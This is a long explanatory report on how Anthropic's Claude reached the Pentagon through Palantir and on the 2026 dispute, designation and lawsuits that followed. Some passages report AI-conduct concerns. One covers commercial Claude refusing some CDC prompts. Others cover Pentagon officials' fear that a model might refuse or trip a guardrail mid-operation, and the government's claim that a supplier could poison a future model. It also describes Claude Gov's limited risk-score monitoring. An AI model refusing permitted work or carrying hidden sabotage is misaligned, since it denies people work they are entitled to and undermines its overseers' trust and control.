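# Palantir's technology chief says he does not regret working with Anthropic

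## How Anthropic's AI came to the Pentagon through Palantir, 2024 to 2025

In an interview published on 29 October 2026, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, told Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery that he did not regret working with the AI company Anthropic. He said Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thompson had suggested to him that Anthropic's work for the US national security system ran through Palantir. The Pentagon, or US Department of Defense (the administration calls it the Department of War), moved to exclude Anthropic as a supplier in early 2026, after the two could not agree on what the military may do with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. By then, Claude had been in use on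 classified networks for more than a year, and Palantir had helped put it there.

### The two companies

Palantir sells software that pulls together an organisation's scattered data and lets its staff act on it. The company was founded in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and its early work was for government. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, which predates the October 2026 conversation, Sankar recalled that Palantir first set out to sell analysis tools, assuming that its customers had already joined up their data. He called the actual state of that data "a complete mess", and the tools Palantir built to join it up turned out to be the more valuable business. Gotham, its product for defence and intelligence organisations, merges satellite imagery, video, text and sensor readings into one picture of what is happening. Gotham now sits on top of Foundry, a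 product that grew out of work for commercial customers such as Airbus.

Two other Palantir products matter more to the dispute. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects other companies' language models to a customer's data and tools. The Maven Smart System is software for military intelligence analysis and targeting. The Pentagon uses Maven widely enough that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed it among the department's "enterprise" platforms. The office was using these platforms to give staff access to AI models inside software they already worked with, but it did not name the models.

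Sankar joined Palantir in 2006 as its thirteenth employee. In *Professional Biography*, which he supplied to Congress, Sankar (2024) takes credit for the role of "forward deployed engineer", who works alongside the customer and adapts the software on the spot. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, has written that Sankar also became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve in 2025, in Detachment 201, a new unit for technology executives. So when Sankar talks about the Pentagon, he is talking about his company's customer and his own part-time employer.

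Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh safety and social effects alongside profit. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, gives the company's own account of its founding, legal form and product. Claude, first released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and summarise documents. With suitable tools, it can also act for its user, for instance by running a search or executing the code it has written. Claude makes mistakes, and it can answer the same request in different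 ways because it draws each answer from a range of probable ones. Anthropic's lawyers included this weakness in the complaint because it bears on what the company will let the military do with Claude.

### Who does what

Anthropic makes the model. A cloud provider, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs it on computers that meet the government's rules for classified data. Palantir connects it to the customer's data and tools. Without that connection, a language model is of limited use to an intelligence analyst, since it has no access to secret information or to anything that happened after its training.

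In a hypothetical example, an analyst at a naval command asks an application built on AIP which cargo ships in a certain strait have behaved oddly over the past month. Palantir's software checks which databases she is cleared to use, then passes her question to Claude with a list of searches the model may request. Claude turns "behaved oddly" into specific signs, such as a ship switching off its transponder or making an unscheduled port call, and writes a search for each. Palantir's software runs the searches against ship-tracking records and port reports and returns forty entries, several of them in Arabic. Claude translates those, sets aside the ships delayed by a storm, and drafts a paragraph about the remaining four, citing the record behind each statement. Palantir's software shows the paragraph next to a map marking the four ships and logs the exchange. If the analyst wants a new satellite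 photograph of one ship, she presses a button and Palantir's software sends the request to whoever schedules the satellites.

Claude handles the language in this work by interpreting vague questions, reading reports and writing up the results. The permissions, data, map, log and button are all Palantir's. AWS supplies the computers the model runs on, and nobody at Anthropic sees any of it.

Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, put the model's share at about 10% to 20% of any given piece of customised Palantir software. Reed Albergotti is the technology editor of the news site Semafor, and the figure is his account of talks with unnamed people at Palantir. He gives it in the section of the article for his own views and does not say whether it measures code, functions or cost. Palantir's staff also have an obvious reason to think highly of the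 other 80% to 90%, which is what they sell. The figure is still plausible as a rough description. Albergotti wrote that Palantir often uses language models to make its programs easier to operate, or for particular data-mining tasks where the same input need not always give the same output, and that matches the example above. But even a small part of the software can add much of its usefulness. Without Claude, the naval analyst would still have her map and her databases, but she would have to write the searches and read forty reports herself.

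### From the 2024 partnership to the Pentagon agreement

Anthropic offered Claude to the government through Amazon before it did so through Palantir. Around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, Anthropic announced that two of its earlier models were available in the AWS marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer credits that relationship with making Anthropic the first company of its kind on classified systems. The arrangement with Amazon did not supply software that analysts and officers already used.

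On 7 November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that, together with AWS, they would give US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AIP. The models ran using SageMaker, an AWS service for operating AI models, in an environment for which Palantir held the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation. That level covers classified data up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models*, 2024). The companies described the intended work in general terms and did not mention targeting. They said the models would process large volumes of data quickly, spot trends, review documents, and help officials make decisions under time pressure, while leaving the decisions to the officials.

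Sankar spoke for Palantir in the announcement and was plainly pleased with the deal. He called Palantir the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. As evidence of what the combination could do, he cited a large American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, running on AIP and Claude, to automate much of its underwriting (deciding which risks to insure and at what price), cutting a two-week process to three hours. This is a sales example, and insurance is very different from intelligence work, but it does show that the two companies' products were already working together in the private sector before they offered the combination to the government.

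Each party got something it could not easily have had alone. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that companies that have already mastered the government's contracting requirements have a head start in selling AI to it. Anthropic was a three-year-old start-up with little such experience, and its own clearance to support top secret projects took 18 months of vetting. Working inside Palantir's accredited environment let Anthropic reach classified users through a firm they already knew. Palantir got one of the best models then available for a product whose value depends on the models it connects, and AWS got more use of its government cloud. The agencies got a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab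 whose AI officials could use on classified networks.

In April 2025 the two companies extended their arrangement when Anthropic joined FedStart, a Palantir programme that lets other software firms run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment instead of building a compliant one from scratch. Anthropic joined to offer federal employees its own application, Claude for Enterprise, rather than a model working inside Palantir's software. This time the host was Google Cloud, and the service followed the security standards for sensitive but unclassified work (FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the government's scheme for approving cloud services, and the Pentagon's Impact Level 5). Anthropic stood to reach millions of federal workers, and Palantir gained a prominent client for FedStart.

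From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of the model that Anthropic had adapted for government, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. This was undisputed in the later lawsuit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic announced the models in June. They refuse less often when a request involves classified material, and they are better at reading intelligence documents, at languages that matter to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Also in 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and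 the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's CDAO awarded agreements directly to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon could spend, though reports of a "$200 million contract" make it sound like money already paid. Anthropic's two-year agreement was for prototypes. Anthropic said it would help the Pentagon find promising uses, build working prototypes tuned on the department's data, and share what it knew about how adversaries might use AI. In its lawsuit, Anthropic calls this its first direct agreement with CDAO. The Pentagon gained access to engineers at four competing labs and avoided relying on just one.

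The July agreement left Palantir's role in place, and Anthropic's announcement named Palantir as the partner through which Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks". By March 2026, according to press reports cited in Anthropic's complaint, Claude was the most widely used frontier model in the Pentagon and the only one on its classified systems. Albergotti, writing a few weeks earlier, had called it "one of the few" available for classified use. The Pentagon had come to rely on Claude, which reached it partly through Palantir's software, and on either account it had few alternatives.

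### What Anthropic would not allow

Read literally, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force when the Palantir partnership began, would have ruled out much of what an army does. Customers could not use Claude to produce, modify or design weapons. They also could not use it to track a person's location or communications without consent, and the examples of forbidden tracking included "battlefield management applications". Law enforcement agencies could use it for back-office work and, within limits, for finding missing persons, but for little else.

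In the same document, Anthropic reserved the right to agree different restrictions with particular government customers, to suit their mission and legal powers, if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. The clause is still in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as of late 2026. Anthropic used it as early as mid-2024, when it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and providing advance warning of military activity. The bans on weapons work, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies.

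Anthropic loosened these restrictions considerably in eighteen months. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's use through partner platforms permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, as well as analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human oversight) throughout.

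In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained both objections in February 2026, after the dispute had become public. His case against mass surveillance rested on values and gaps in the law. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. He had no objection to lawful foreign intelligence work. His argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day prove vital to national defence. But he considered today's models too unreliable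 to run them. A better model could therefore remove much of the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. The court called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's more limited monitoring records a risk score for each prompt, but the scores do not go to Anthropic, and the monitoring cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic relied on its customers to keep their agreements, and on the companies whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon, which had agreed to the usage policy themselves.

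This put Palantir in an odd position. Albergotti wrote in 2026 that Palantir, as a matter of principle, does not try to control what the US government does with its technology. That is his wording, not a Palantir statement, but it fits the criticism the company attracts. Its opponents in the United States and Europe object to its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police, and want Palantir to impose more restrictions. The two companies' principles conflict when a customer wants to do something lawful that Anthropic forbids. In Amodei's own example, an agency that may legally buy Americans' location records wants to search them in bulk. Under the principle Albergotti describes, that choice belongs to the agency, but Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude for the search, even within Palantir's software.

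The policy does not seem to have caused such problems for the Pentagon in 2025. Anthropic says the department raised no concerns about the policy while working under it, and Amodei wrote that, to his company's knowledge, the two prohibitions had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. The trouble began with law enforcement work. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. Albergotti cited two anonymous senior officials and did not name the contractors, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public account of the episode is the administration's.

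The officials complained that Anthropic might be enforcing its rules selectively, for political reasons, and that its terms were vague enough to be interpreted broadly. The political complaint is hard to reconcile with the dates. Anthropic's restrictions on law enforcement were already in its June 2024 policy, before Donald Trump won the election, and Albergotti noted that the position was an old one. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Anthropic did not define what counted as domestic surveillance in police work, whereas OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring of individuals, which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable. This was a practical problem for the contractors because in some cases Claude, through AWS, was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, so they had no equivalent if Anthropic refused.

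Albergotti compared the situation with Microsoft Excel, which an agency can use to count weapons or pencils without asking permission. Pentagon officials were coming to a similar view. That same autumn, in talks about a further deployment of Claude, they told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses".

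## The conversation between Anthropic and Palantir, and the break with the Pentagon, January to February 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating over "all lawful uses" when US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. By mid-February, news outlets were reporting that the military had used Claude in the raid, that someone at Anthropic had talked to Palantir about it, and that Palantir had told the Pentagon about the conversation.

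### Claude's part in the raid

Very little is public about what Claude did. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who said the military used the model during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role, but reported that the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the use to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir but did not establish exactly what the military used Claude for. Anthropic would not say whether the military had used Claude at all.

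Albergotti gave the most concrete detail, reporting that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation. He also argued that it played "no meaningful role" in seizing Maduro, because the technology is not yet good enough. That is his opinion, but it is compatible with what Axios' sources said. Claude could have been in use during the raid without affecting how it went if, for example, it summarised incoming reports for officials watching from a distance.

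Neither side has claimed that the raid broke Anthropic's usage policy. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with the policy in every case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a principal negotiator with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the terms "clearly permitted" the use Anthropic had questioned. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Claude was surveilling Americans or firing weapons on its own. So whatever Anthropic said to Palantir, it was probably not objecting to a breach of its two remaining prohibitions.

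### What Anthropic said to Palantir

The fullest account comes from a senior Pentagon official who spoke to Albergotti anonymously. At one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic, soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved of this use of its technology. The executive was alarmed that Anthropic might resist the use of Claude in a military operation, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

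Other versions differ in how hostile they make the conversation sound. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior administration official, also unnamed, who said an Anthropic executive had reached out to ask *whether* the raid had used Claude. The official said the way the executive asked implied possible disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". In the Journal's version, as SAN gives it, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart *how* the military had used the model. A supplier might ask that just to find out how its product had performed. How hostile the conversation sounds also depends on whether Anthropic got in touch specifically to ask about the raid or somebody brought it up at a scheduled meeting.

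Michael told the story on the record in March, on the *All-In* podcast. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he too described a question about whether Claude had been part of the raid. His memo of 2 March used stronger language, accusing "Anthropic leadership" of questioning the technology's use "during a time of active military operations". He later said in a court declaration that he meant a comment by one Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, to a supplier of operational support software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which quotes both documents, does not identify the supplier or the operation, but the description fits Palantir and the Maduro raid.

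Anthropic called the account Albergotti had heard "false". Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the matter with industry partners, or expressed concerns to them, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This denied any complaint, but routine technical discussions at a regular check-in between the two companies could have included a question about how Claude had run that night. Anthropic's evidence in court also suggested a misunderstanding. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, stated that before the Pentagon moved against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. The government did not dispute this.

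All the versions are consistent with ordinary contact between the two companies after the raid, and none of them has Anthropic asking Palantir to restrict or withdraw Claude. The claim that Anthropic disapproved rests on the impression of one unnamed Palantir executive, which the public knows of only through Pentagon and administration officials. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that somebody at Anthropic asked about the raid in a technical meeting and the executive took the question as a warning. Palantir could settle much of this, but neither Albergotti nor Axios quotes anyone there on the conversation. The radio station WFMD said in a report on the dispute that Palantir could not immediately be reached for comment.

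Palantir had good reason to be nervous. Albergotti wrote that military planners worried that, in the middle of an operation, they might no longer be able to use software from a company like Palantir because using it broke another company's rules. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude, the failure would have shown up in Palantir's product. But reporting the conversation put Palantir's own supplier at risk. By mid-February, a senior Pentagon official had told Fox News that the department might require all its vendors and contractors to certify that they used no Anthropic models, a requirement that would have applied to Palantir.

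### The argument over "all lawful uses"

The contract dispute began before the conversation with Palantir, in the autumn talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving staff access to commercial AI models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its two prohibitions. From 4 December, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then extended the demand to all AI suppliers in a memo of 9 January to the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Three days later, at the Texas headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company,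 SpaceX, he announced that Grok, the model made by Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," according to the Pentagon's own report of the speech, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Albergotti took the line as a veiled reference to Anthropic, although Hegseth did not name the company.

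Michael said on the podcast that the Palantir conversation had made him wonder what would happen in the next such operation if "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He said he took the worry to Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative, which he called a "whoa moment". He then approached OpenAI, and said he wanted several AI companies on identical terms so that he had a backup.

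Military officials also objected on principle, telling Albergotti that suppliers have no role in dictating how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. Fortune (2026) reported a blunter remark from Michael, who said a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things". Albergotti, who had some sympathy with this view, cited the alarming precedent of Musk, who reportedly cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, in the middle of a Ukrainian military operation because he feared the operation would escalate the war.

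Anthropic responded to the practical fear by saying it could not do the same with Claude. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's own systems. That rules out the Starlink scenario but not fully Michael's, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, which reduces the risk, although no test can cover every request. Accepting "all lawful uses" would not by itself have solved this problem, because the clause would have changed what the Pentagon was entitled to ask of Claude but not how the model was trained.

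Anthropic said it did not want to make military decisions. Its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. In other words, the company wanted to rule out two kinds of work in advance and have no say in anything else.

The Pentagon's best reply was that such categories have unclear boundaries. The senior official who spoke to Axios said there was considerable grey area around both prohibitions, and that the military could not be expected to negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Suppose forty unmanned drones are approaching a base, and the commander wants an AI system to choose which to shoot down first, with no time for a person to approve each shot. Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon would seem to cover this, but the contract restricted "lethal autonomous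 warfare", and shooting down an unmanned drone kills nobody. Someone has to decide which reading applies, and the commander would not have time to consult lawyers during the attack.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed just such a wait at a meeting on 4 December, telling him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic responded that it had offered contract language expressly disavowing any authority over how the government conducts its missions. Both positions appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and they are not strictly incompatible. Anthropic may have meant the offer of exceptions as a concession that would let its rules bend in an emergency, but the Pentagon understood it as a requirement to call a software company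 in the middle of a battle.

Anthropic objected to using lawfulness as the test. Amodei pointed to gaps in surveillance law and warned Michael that a system like Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so an official could begin a lawful search and end up with an unlawful result. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the department had not accepted. In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

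Albergotti answered this kind of argument with an analogy. The maker of a fighter jet may tell the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it does not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed the limit. By the same logic, Anthropic should have issued its warning and left the decision to the customer. The analogy has some force for weapons reliability but much less for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because Claude would be too good at the job. A pilot who pushes the plane too far has also chosen the risk, unlike the people whose records an agency searches.

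Both sides accepted in principle that the dispute could end with Anthropic no longer supplying the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute defending the Pentagon's position, allows that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it. Amodei had repeatedly told Michael that if Anthropic was the wrong supplier, it would help the Pentagon move to another. However, the Pentagon was not ready to switch. The official who complained to Axios about grey areas also conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

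### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

The dispute became public over the next few weeks. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. The first reports about the Palantir conversation followed almost immediately. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic. He said the department's partners had to be willing to help American troops "win in any fight".

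On 24 February, seven weeks after the raid, Amodei and Heck met Hegseth and several of his most senior officials, including Michael and the department's top lawyer. Axios' list of those present includes nobody from Palantir. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he also brought up the Palantir conversation. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns about the raid, or had even mentioned it to Palantir beyond standard operating conversations.

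Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would cut the company off from the Pentagon and its partners, and from other agencies, and designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangers government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The government had used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior official told Axios that the aim this time would be to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

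Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Michael's account offers a partial defence, which is that a supplier could do more harm the more the military depends on it. That explains the Pentagon's worry, but not why anyone who really expected sabotage would want to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software. A Pentagon official had given Axios a plainer explanation before the meeting, saying the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

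At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "veto power" over military operations.

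One sentence in Hegseth's post was aimed at companies like Palantir. It said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have ended Palantir's relationship with Anthropic, including work for private customers such as the insurer Sankar had boasted about in 2024. The order was hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, in which Hegseth said Anthropic would go on serving the Pentagon for up to six months, because much of that service reached the military through Palantir and other contractors covered by the ban. The government's lawyers disowned the sentence in court within a month, but Palantir had no such assurance when Hegseth posted it.

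Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Michael nevertheless kept negotiating with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei a revised draft of the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letters formally designating it a supply chain risk.

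## What the exclusion of Anthropic forbids, and the court rulings on it, March to December 2026

Hegseth's letters, dated 3 March, barred much less than his 27 February post, which had forbidden military contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The letters excluded Anthropic from certain Pentagon purchases, whether it sold to the department directly or through a contractor. Palantir could still use Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. The exact limits on that use depend on two statutes, a removal order, and two court rulings that reached opposite results within a month of each other.

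### The determination and the removal order

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the narrower one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Other agencies can also use the broader one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under either law, the secretary may exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" if he determines in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws' definitions of the risk look almost alike, but the small differences turned out to matter. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the section 3252 definition in her August ruling. The 2018 act's definition appears in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*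 (2026), the September opinion of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| By what means | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
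| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation, or the information on it |
| What the secretary can block | Supplies for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency |
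| Who must hear of it | Committees of Congress, with an account of the alternatives considered | The supplier, in advance, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

In a memo on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's leaders to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, by 1 September. The memo also applied the prohibition to all contracts with the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military, and required officials to write it into current and future contracts. This went beyond section 3252, because the removal order also covers software that is not part of a national security system, such as a program for booking meeting rooms at an army base. The order was still much narrower than Hegseth's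 post, because it applied only to Pentagon systems and contracts, not to the rest of a contractor's business.

Many companies were too worried to rely on that distinction. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, and law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

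### Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under the 2018 law. In the California case, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. On 27 August, she granted Anthropic summary judgment (a ruling without a trial when the important facts are undisputed) on all but one of its claims, though she dismissed some of them against particular agencies.

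Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

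Lin inferred the government's motive from its own words and from the timing. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post. In a four-page memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the factors that had raised the risk. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and its records did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

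The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin thought the government had undercut this claim by also arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, she reasoned, Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had accepted "all lawful uses", so the refusal alone could not explain the exclusion. The inference is not conclusive, since the Pentagon could have lost its trust in Anthropic because of the refusal. But the government had to prove that the refusal alone would have led to the exclusion, and Lin found that it had not.

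She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Michael had written that the company's contract terms met the definition because they amounted to an "operational veto". Lin answered that the law concerns covert acts by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. If a secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant to trust, the law would hardly limit him.

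The kind of sabotage the government feared also changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and in his next declaration, a week later, Michael wrote only about the risk in updates. The government's lawyers eventually settled on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a new version. However, the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests it first, and the government presented the court with no evidence of tampering from the Pentagon's audit of the Claude models it already had.

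Lin thought the government's other dealings with Anthropic were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. At about the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

The paperwork also had faults. Hegseth sent committees of Congress six identical letters that did not discuss the less intrusive measures he was supposed to have considered. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin held that this denied the company due process, the constitutional right to notice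 and a hearing.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" and asked Lin to assume that he could not have meant it. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the statement, and earlier in the case the lawyers had declined to agree to an injunction against it. Lin accepted that he meant what he said and ruled the ban unlawful. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and use another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

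### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the 2018 law

The appeals court was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, its three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI in the middle of a war, according to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So from April onwards, the exclusion under the 2018 law was in force, even though Lin had suspended the one under section 3252.

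The hearing on 19 May gave Anthropic some hope. One of the judges said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation, but the Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026), and Anthropic challenged that decision too. On 25 September, the court ruled against Anthropic on both challenges, by two votes to one.

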